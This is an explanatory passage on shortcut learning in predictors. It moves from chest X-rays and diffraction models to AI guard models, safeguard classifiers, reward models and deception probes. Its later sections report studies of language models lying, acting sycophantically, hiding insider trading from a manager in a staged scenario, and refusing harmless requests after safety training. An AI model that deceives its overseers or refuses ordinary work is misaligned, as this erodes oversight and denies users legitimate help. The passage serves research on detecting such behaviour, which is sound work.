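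Testers can also give a finished predictor cases where the outcome it predicts is impossible. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) ran a detector of grape diseases on pictures of cassava, maize and tomato plants. Any grape disease it reported was a false alarm, so nobody had to check the labels by hand. But its training pictures included almost no healthy plants, so some false alarms may have occurred simply because the detector had never learned what "no disease" looks like.

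A third version removes the part of the input that should matter. When *Mask of Truth* hid parts of chest X-rays, the models' scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts. The same test on eye photographs found no such evidence for a model that detects glaucoma. The study warns that this model could still use a shortcut, because a misleading cue can lie inside the region doctors examine, and hiding that region hides the cue too.

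Verma trained the news model on randomly shuffled labels and got an AUROC of 0.497. This is good evidence that the training and testing code was not leaking answers, but it is no evidence against a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between Reuters' style and the label.

### When a guard's decisions go with a tag

At the second level of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit, a tester compares the predictor's decisions on cases with and without the cue. The attacks in the AgentDojo-Traj benchmark are prompt injections enclosed in a tag named "information". The tag appears in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Safe steps can have the tag because the label depends on the agent's next action, and an agent can read an attack and then do something harmless.

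Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps that had the tag and 0.4% of those that didn't. The gap between these two rates was 10.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the five other guards.

The steps with the tag also differed from the other steps in the user's request, the history and the proposed action, and their histories contained an attack. Haiku may have been reacting to the attack rather than the tag. Comparing only safe steps removes the difference in safety but leaves all the others, so it doesn't show that Haiku learned to block anything with the tag.

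### Changing only the cue

A paired edit keeps the case the same and changes the cue. Let g(x) be a guard's decision on case x, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow", and let T(x) be the edited case. If the guard always gives the same answer to the same input, the result is the share of n cases in which the edit changes the decision:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))]

The term in the sum is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. Many language models can answer the same input differently on different occasions, so for them the tester estimates the average change in the probability of blocking:

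Δ = (1/n) Σ { Pr[g(T(xᵢ)) = 1] − Pr[g(xᵢ) = 1] }

Luna's results show why the second formula is needed. Its decisions differed in about 6% to 7% of cases between one answer before each edit and one after it. They differed just as often between answers to the same input, so the first difference alone could be mistaken for sensitivity to the edits.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe and half unsafe, before running any guard on the edited versions. One edit renamed the tag "untrusted external content" and kept the text inside it. Another replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. A placebo edit changed only the spacing of the input. They ran every version three times and mixed the versions together, so that any drift in the model over time would affect all of them. The changes in blocking, in percentage points, were:

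| Edit | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed tag | −8.33 | 0.00 |
| Tool names replaced by codes | +11.46 | +1.04 |
| Spacing only (placebo) | −1.56 | +1.04 |

With the placebo effect subtracted, renaming the tag lowered Haiku's blocking by 6.77 points, with a 95% range of 1.61 to 12.82. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so all the changes were in false alarms. It wrongly blocked 53% of the safe steps with the original wording, 36% with the renamed tag and 76% with the coded tool names. The same guard would therefore score considerably better or worse depending on the names the benchmark's designers chose.

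A copy of TS-Guard that always gave the same answer to the same input changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tag was renamed. Luna did not change on average, even though it had a 10.5-point gap at the second level. A gap between cases with and without a cue is therefore a reason to run a paired test but a poor substitute for one.

For Haiku, the 74-point gap and the paired result are not directly comparable, because the paired effect was about 17 points on safe steps alone and the edit renamed the tag without removing it. Haiku may use the tag under either name to recognise text from outside, and renaming it could not show this.

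The result also does not establish that Haiku used a shortcut. The new name makes it clearer that the text is untrusted, which could be a legitimate reason for a guard to treat it differently. Tool names also give some information about what a tool does. The researchers did not have blinded reviewers check that the edits had kept the meaning. A failed paired test proves a shortcut only if the edit leaves the right answer and the relevant evidence unchanged.

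A small average change can also hide larger ones. Renaming the tag and coding the tool names together lowered Haiku's blocking by only 2.60 points because the two effects largely cancelled out. Increases in some cases can likewise offset decreases in others, so a tester should report how many cases moved in each direction.

Paired edits are harder to make in medical images because the editing itself can leave traces. The *RoentMod* model generates modified chest X-rays to help find and correct shortcuts. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays, they also swapped random patches as a placebo.

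### Cues that nobody listed

All these tests depend on someone having thought of the cue or recorded the groups. The Jerusalem Post's report on G-AUDIT, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026), describes a collection of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. G-AUDIT can score the ruler only if someone has noted which photographs contain one. Its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found almost invisible marks, but the researchers had inserted the marks and knew where they were.

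Recording the right attributes may not be enough if a tool scores them one at a time. In the star-and-moon pictures that Geirhos and colleagues describe, each shape appeared only in two diagonally opposite corners. If all four corners are equally common, knowing only that a shape is on the left, or only that it is at the top, gives no information about which shape it is. Each attribute would have a utility of zero, although the two together identify the shape every time.

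Group holdouts have the same limit. Verma would have preferred to hold out whole publishers, but the news collection does not record who published each article. External validation and negative controls can expose a cue that nobody listed, because a predictor may fail at a new hospital or succeed at an absurd task for reasons its testers never considered. The testers then know that something is wrong, but they still need a candidate cue before they can design a paired edit. Explanation methods, which examine how a model reaches its answers, are one way to find candidates.

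## Looking inside a model for shortcuts, and removing them

Explanation methods usually need access to a model's internal calculations, which developers have but buyers often don't. The most familiar method, the heat map, marks the parts of an input that most affected the model's score.

### Heat maps

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient alone can mislead. A model that is already almost certain of COVID-19 may barely react to a small change in a hospital's watermark, even if the watermark is what made it certain. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image and brightening it in small steps until it becomes the real one:

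influence of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x

Here f is the model's score, x is the real image and b is the blank one. The influences of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b). Suppose the score is 0.1 for the blank image and 0.9 for an X-ray, and the influences of the watermark's pixels add up to 0.6. The watermark then accounts for three quarters of the 0.8 rise in the score.

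Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a coarser map. For each region, it adds up the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected there, weighting each pattern by its effect on the score.

A heat map shows where in an image something influenced the model, but not what the model is responding to there. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model is responding to cloudy tissue or to the grain of a particular scanner. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can rank the inputs very differently. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models, since models with equal scores can follow different rules.

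Thousands of heat maps are too many to study one by one, so in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted them by computer. They made a heat map for every image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size, measured how similar each pair was, and grouped the similar ones. A person then looked at a few examples from each group. For the horse photographs, one group of maps was brightest on the copyright tag instead of the horse.

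This approach can reveal a cue that nobody had listed, which the tests from outside the model rarely do. It works best when the cue appears in the same place each time. A ruler that lies at a different angle in every skin photograph may not produce a recognisable group.

*Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) applies a related method to X-ray diffraction patterns, which have peaks at the angles where a crystal scatters X-rays most strongly. The researchers averaged the influences within each class of material and grouped the averages. The groups matched similarities between crystal structures, which is some evidence that the model used the physics. But averaging can hide a shortcut that the model uses for only some cases in a class, whereas Lapuschkin's method would separate those cases out.

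### Two networks and a titanium alloy

In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks that used diffraction patterns to estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, was in each of two crystal forms. One network had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and the other on the same photographs and then on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers finished training both on the same 250 real patterns.

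Both networks were highly accurate in conventional tests. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, heat maps and robustness tests showed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces. The simulated patterns probably helped because the network learned about the peaks from them before it was exposed to the noise of a real instrument.

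The maps were useful here because physicists already knew where the signal should be. Inspectors using a model to predict factory accidents have no such reference, so an unexpected input highlighted on a map could be either a shortcut or a warning sign they had missed.

The robustness tests also mattered because a heat map can misrepresent a sound model. *SPEAR* (2026), which presents a method for making explanations of diffraction models more reliable, states that explanations of accurate models often highlight the wrong part of the data, or track signal strength even when it is irrelevant to the answer. A heat map that highlights noise is therefore a reason to alter the noise and check whether the prediction changes.

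### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

People who judge an explanation usually know what they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't. They planted cues in image collections, trained models that verifiably relied on those cues, and tried three types of explanation: heat maps and similar methods, scores for how strongly a human concept affects the output, and lists of the training cases that most influenced a prediction.

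None of the three worked well when the user did not know the cue in advance. They did especially badly on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur covers a whole region and has no outline, so a heat map can look much the same whether the model relies on the blur or uses the background for some other reason. Heat maps and similar methods also gave false alarms, indicating that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not.

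*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more hopeful results. It measures how well explanations distinguish models that rely on a planted cue from models that do not, without assuming that the user knows the cue. It found that explanations often contain much of the information needed to tell these models apart, but in a form that people usually cannot see. The two results are compatible because a developer with a clean model for comparison could train software to spot the difference, while a doctor looking at a single map would probably miss it.

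Both studies used planted cues because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. They are better evidence of how explanations fail than of how often explanations succeed on real data, where several unknown cues may overlap. A heat map can suggest a cue to test with a paired edit, but a reasonable-looking map is weak evidence that the model has no shortcut.

### Probes

A network turns an input into a score through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe tests whether those activations contain information about an attribute, such as a patient's age. The tester keeps the network fixed, runs many cases through it, and records the activations at one layer. The tester then trains the probe, a separate model, to predict the attribute from these activations and scores it on new cases. The probe is usually simple, often a weighted sum, because a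 powerful one might compute the attribute itself. Researchers also use probes to look for deception in language models.

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) probed separate networks trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), collapsed lung tissue and any abnormality in chest X-rays. None of the networks was trained to predict age, but probes on their last activations estimated it with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4. The disease networks had therefore kept some information about age, though much less than the images contained.

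### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose the last step of a network computes

risk score = 3 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

where h₁ follows the amount of fluid around the lungs and h₂ follows the patient's age. A probe would recover age perfectly from h₂, although age has no effect on the score. If the 0 became a 2, the probe would give exactly the same result, but the score would now rise with age. In a real network, age and disease are mixed across many activations, so nobody can settle the matter by reading a single weight.

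A model's use of age may be appropriate, because some diseases are more common in older patients. A probe cannot show whether a model does not use age, uses it properly or uses it as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues have direct evidence of this. They trained some networks to detect pleural effusion on data in which patients with and without it had similar ages, and others on data in which the patients with it were about a decade older. They then compared networks from both groups whose probes predicted age with similar error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on biased data. A hospital with only the probe results would have considered the two groups equally risky.

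### Shortcut testing

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, Brown and colleagues vary how strongly it encodes the attribute and check what else changes. They call this shortcut testing. It works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts age as well as disease from the same activations.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared layers keep more information about age, and a negative one makes them discard it.
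3. Train many networks with different numbers. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five networks at each.
4. Measure how well each network detects disease, how accurately a new probe can recover age from it, and how much its error rates vary with age.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, meaning that their error rates vary more with age.

Step 5 uses a rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness. If shortcuts cause the unfairness, networks with less information about age should be fairer, and the correlation should be negative. These were the results when age was the suspected shortcut:

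| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Pleural effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Pleural effusion, balanced data | Close to 0 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, in skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The researchers strengthened or removed the link themselves, so the first three rows are what one would expect if the test works. The biased data also gave the highest AUROC for detecting disease, 0.90 compared with 0.88 for the other two, so the least fair networks would have scored best on a benchmark made from the same data.

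The acne result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the model is free of shortcuts. Acne had by far the largest age gap, the network encoded age strongly, and it was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause, and suggest other causes, such as too few older patients or acne looking different at that age. But the correlation of −0.18 is only a little weaker than the −0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

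Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute such as age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In the original X-ray data, removing information about age made the networks slightly fairer but worse at finding disease, so age may have been partly a useful input. They found no such trade-off when they tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart use race. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (a correlation of 0.47, positive because this test measured the probe's accuracy instead of its error), and some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original.

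Shortcut testing requires retraining the model dozens of times, so a hospital that bought only the finished predictor cannot do it. Its results describe a method of training, because each of the 125 networks differs slightly from the model in use. The test also requires a record of the attribute for each patient, and it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Splitting activations into features

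Probes look for an attribute that someone has chosen. Other methods try to list whatever a network represents. Single neurons are poor units for such a list, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, instead rebuilds each set of activations h from a long list of directions d:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

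Training keeps most of the strengths a at zero for any one case, so each direction is more likely to stand for one thing. A person looks at the cases in which a direction is strongest and names it, for example "text in the corner". Setting that direction's strength to zero and running the rest of the network shows whether the score depends on it.

This last step matters most for shortcuts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding components whose activations are causally responsible for a behaviour, and naming a direction is not evidence that it causes the behaviour. Naming also depends on a person recognising what the cases have in common, and they could miss a faint blur here just as they do in a heat map.

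Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that a shortcut does not occupy a single part of a network that developers could find and cut out. They used four types of image network and three collections of pictures, and divided each network into six blocks of layers. Some blocks learned from clean images, and the rest learned from images in which a cue almost always matched the label. By changing which blocks saw the cue, they measured how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy.

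One network misclassified 7% of clean test images after training on clean data, and 52% after training on images with a strong watermark in the corner. No single block accounted for the whole increase in errors. The earlier blocks mostly encoded the watermark, and the later ones mostly stopped using the core features.

When the last block learned from clean images and all the others learned from images with the cue, the network recovered between 67% and 88% of the lost accuracy, depending on the network and the images. The earlier blocks therefore still contained much of the information about the core features, but the last block was not using it. A developer with enough clean data could recover much of the lost accuracy by retraining only the end of the network, though the remaining loss could still matter for a safety decision.

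Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the layers encoding a cue varied with the network and the cue. Networks encoded the watermark in earlier layers than a link between gender and hair colour. A repair aimed at particular layers in one model may therefore fail in another.

*Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) combines several methods to check for a shortcut in a network that estimates depth from images of projected stripes. The researchers suspected that the network relied on the typical shapes of objects instead of the stripes. They planned to use probes to examine what it encoded, heat maps to see which parts of the image influenced its output, and a test on a featureless flat plane. Only the plane test separates the two explanations directly, because the plane has stripes to measure but no familiar shape to recognise.

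### Three ways to remove a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the training data or the training method. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 patients: 475 men with pleural effusion, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. A model can classify 95% of these patients correctly by recognising only their sex.

Reweighting makes the rare groups count for more. If each of the 50 unusual patients counts 19 times, all four groups have equal weight and sex no longer predicts the disease. But reweighting adds no new patients, so the model may memorise the 25 women among those 50. A related method, Group DRO, trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently handles worst.

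Invariance methods use data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to look for features from which the same rule predicts best in all of them. If a watermark is strongly linked to disease at one hospital and weakly at another, no single rule that uses it is best at both, so training discourages the model from relying on it. These methods cannot remove a cue that works equally well in all the environments. They might therefore fail to remove reliance on raised shoulders, which DeGrave and colleagues found in X-rays of infected patients in both of their datasets.

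Feature disentanglement divides the activations into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the unwanted attribute. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how much the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how heavily that counts. A different approach, adversarial training, rewards the network for activations from which a second model cannot predict the attribute.

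Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods of rebalancing, adversarial training and disentanglement. In one experiment, they selected chest X-rays so that sex matched the presence of pleural effusion in 95% of the training cases, as in the example above. They tested the models on the usual test images and on a set in which the link was reversed. They also measured how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the activations meant for the disease, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

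| Method | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure the dependence D. Without any correction, the model did worse than chance when the spurious correlation was reversed. Rebalancing recovered nearly all of the lost performance, and adding disentanglement improved the AUROC by only 0.01.

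The rebalanced and adversarial models encoded sex about equally strongly (67% and 69%), but their AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.64 when the link was reversed. A developer who judged the repairs only by how well a probe could still recover sex would have missed this difference.

Removing the information can still help. Müller and Berens also trained models to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans to which they had added an artificial filter. When the link between the filter and drusen was reversed, rebalancing alone gave an AUROC of 0.90, and rebalancing with distance correlation gave 0.98. A classifier could detect the filter from the disease activations 80% of the time with rebalancing alone and 55% of the time with distance correlation added. Disentanglement by mutual information did almost as well but took much longer to train.

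These good results were for a strong shortcut that the researchers knew about and had recorded for every image. The methods helped less when the cue was more weakly linked to the label. On a set of handwritten digits, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than about 85% of the training cases. The benchmark also tested one cue at a time, and Müller and Berens point out that a model may rely on another cue when developers remove the first.

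### When one cue replaces another

This happened in Hill and colleagues' study of knee X-rays, where models predicted whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of more than 25,000 X-rays. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. Models trained on the same X-rays could also identify the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%.

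The researchers tried to remove such cues, but Dartmouth Health describes the attempts as "only marginally successful", because the models learned other hidden patterns. Brandon Hill said that a model prevented from learning one element "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

The cues overlap, which makes them hard to remove. A model might recognise a clinic from the position of a label, the black boxes that cover patients' names, or the traces of a particular machine. Cropping out the labels leaves the boxes and the traces, which still identify the clinic. Even if developers manage to hide the clinic completely, sex and race may still help to predict who drinks beer.

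The knee study is an extreme case because the models had only shortcuts to learn. A model that detects arthritis can use the joint itself when it loses a cue. In Müller and Berens's X-ray experiment, models that could no longer rely on sex got better at finding disease, so removing one shortcut does not always lead a model to another. How often it does probably depends on how clear the real signs of disease are compared with the remaining cues.

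A developer who has removed a watermark should therefore treat the retrained model as a new one. Repeating the test that exposed the watermark can confirm that the model no longer relies on it, but a model that now relies on the scanner's noise would pass that test too. The developer has to search for other cues again and validate the model at hospitals whose data played no part in choosing the repair. Such checks are still uncommon. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of research published between 2010 and 2024, found that most machine learning studies in the field did not report or test for shortcuts.

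## Predictors that judge AI systems

Developers also use predictors to judge other AI systems. A safeguard classifier estimates whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, a reward model estimates which of two answers a person would prefer, and a deception detector estimates whether a language model is lying. Shortcuts are harder to rule out here than in medicine because developers can rarely observe the outcome that matters, and no test can establish what a user intended or whether a model meant to mislead.

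Researchers therefore create most of the cases themselves. They write harmful requests or have a language model write them, and they instruct or train models to lie. Any difference in how they create the positive and negative cases can become a cue for the predictor, as the source of an X-ray did in the early COVID-19 datasets and tool names did in the audit of guards for AI agents.

### Keywords in safeguard classifiers

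The developers of WildGuard, a safeguard classifier, trained it on large numbers of requests that a language model had written. The safe ones are mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, and the fraction compares how common the label is when the word is present with how common it is overall. The five strongest signs of a safe request were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", which have little to do with safety.

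The researchers then strung together up to 100 of the words most associated with harmful requests. These strings asked for nothing, so the right answer was "safe". WildGuard and a similar model, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of them as the number of such words grew, while random words did not have the same effect. Nobody sends a chatbot strings like these, so the researchers also tested six safeguard models on six public datasets. For WildGuard, they compared the words in each dataset's safe requests with those in its training data:

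| Dataset | Words typical of safe requests | Words typical of harmful requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |

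Keywords cannot fully explain the differences in precision. Precision was highest on XSTest, where the mix of words was closest to the training data, but it differed by more than 50 points between WildGuardTest and ORBench, which have similar mixes. WildGuardTest comes from the same team as the training data, while ORBench was designed to expose needless refusals. Precision also depends on the share of harmful requests in a dataset.

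To estimate how much the keywords contributed, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each request. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, so the score of the shuffled version is an estimate of their influence. They subtracted part of it from the original score:

adjusted score = f(x) − α × λ × f(shuffled x)

The weight λ depends on the share of keywords in the request, and α sets how much to remove. They corrected separately for the words typical of harmful and of safe requests. These are WildGuard's averages over the six datasets:

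| Keyword influence removed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful words, α = 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Harmful words, α = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Safe words, α = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Removing the influence of harmful words prevented some false alarms, but the model also missed more harmful requests. Those words had produced many of its correct answers as well as its errors, and the correction did not replace them with another signal. Some of their influence was probably legitimate, since a word like "threats" is weak but real evidence that a request is harmful.

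Similar problems affect probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent and found that their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed, which means they almost always ranked malicious requests below harmless ones. The probes clearly relied on those words, but deleting them may also have created a new cue associated with the wrong label. A cleaner test in the paper, using harmless and malicious requests that share the same vocabulary but differ in intent, exposed further weaknesses in the usual probes.

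### Shortcuts in safety training

Safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, can also teach it the same shortcuts. After this training, models often get nearly perfect safety scores but refuse many harmless requests. To find out why, Liu and colleagues tracked a model through training that rewarded it for safe responses.

In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and refusals came to depend heavily on the standard formatting around a request. From step 40 to step 100, this dependence weakened, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to sensitive words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability", which are common in ordinary questions about computer security. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum, which would have made training look successful to a developer who watched only the reward,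 but left little to push the model towards judging what the user wanted.

The training curves are only indirect evidence for this account, but the researchers also tested a remedy based on it. They hid one word of a harmful request at a time and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. They had another model write harmless requests containing the most influential words, and trained the chatbot to answer them. They also trained it to make the same decision when the formatting was hidden. Together, these changes reduced needless refusals by more than 58%.

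### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people like. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, developers collect pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The usual formula turns the rewards r for answers A and B into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

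Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of the pairs. A reward model that only counts words will fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It will then predict 70% of the choices correctly, including in held-out pairs from the same collection. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as shortcuts of this kind.

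A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in most predictors, because developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the chatbot will write longer ones, whether or not they are better. The reward model will soon be scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

Sycophancy can also come from the labels. If the people who compared the answers preferred flattery, a reward model that favours it predicts their preferences correctly. The error is then label bias, because their choices were a poor proxy for the quality of the answers. Testing the model on more choices by the same people would not reveal the error.

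Ye and colleagues penalise a reward model when its rewards correlate with listed features, such as length. They report that this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of preference data. However, someone still has to list each feature. Removing every link with length could also remove useful information, because a long answer is sometimes better because it is complete.

### What a deception probe learns

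The best-known deception probe comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then had it make a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale. They recorded the model's activations but left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They then trained the probe to identify which instruction the model had received.

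The label therefore marks an instruction to pretend, as a proxy for an intention to deceive. Even so, the probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 in staged scenarios, including one in which a model acting as a trading assistant could conceal insider trading from its manager. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers in role-play scenarios while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the code, which set the cut-off using scores for single tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected the mistake, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

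Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets, using a smaller model, and found an average AUROC of 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false to 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a developer with only one dataset would see a nearly perfect detector. The high scores might reflect real signs of one type of deception or cues from the way the researchers staged it, and testing on held-out examples from the same dataset cannot distinguish the two.

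The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the wording after seeing the test results. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and use a probe designed to detect it.

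### When the prompt or the wording gives away the answer

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues behind such scores. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. The true answers came from the models as ordinary assistants, and the false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The instructions at the start of each conversation therefore revealed the label. To remove this cue, the researchers put both the true and the false answers after the character's instructions.

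They also checked whether probes confuse truth with obedience. In this test, a model has to answer a question like "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Instructions reveal the label | Same instructions for both | Brackets test |
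|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe's performance hardly changed when the instructions stopped revealing the label, probably because the instructions had been useless as a cue in its training data too. It still failed the brackets test, as did nearly all the earlier probes. The new probe passed because its training data included questions for which the instructions required a wrong answer. But the researchers designed that data with these particular cues in mind, and they expect that other cues remain. On another model, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all their tests for specific cues but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's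 instructions.

These results are strong evidence that the probes do not measure truth alone. They are weaker evidence about deception, because von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A detector of deceptive intent could be right not to flag a model that is playing a flat-earther because someone asked it to.

Wording can reveal whether an answer is a lie as much as instructions can. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, includes several kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one set in which a model is instructed to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. Another uses models trained to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. The hardest set asks models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions, and "I do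 not know" counts as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it does know.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in one dataset were denials of knowledge. A rule that checks only the reply's text for such a denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this cue, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, both worded "I do not know the answer." On these replies, detectors based on how the model's activations change when it plays deceptive characters did no better for Llama than random directions in activation space.

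The researchers built another detector by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, and made the model give the same denial to both. This detector did separate lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Activations can therefore contain information about what a model knows that can't be seen in its words, but a benchmark score shows this only when the lies and honest denials have the same wording.

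### What would count as a valid example

Better controls are of limited use if the examples labelled "deceptive" are not deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of reliable examples is the main obstacle in this field. They are concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A valid positive example would have to meet at least four conditions:

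1. The model believes that what it says is false, in the conversation where it says it. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to make it admit otherwise. The instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

2. The model is trying to mislead someone. In an early version of one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question and said that the answer would help build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a deceiver would hardly announce.

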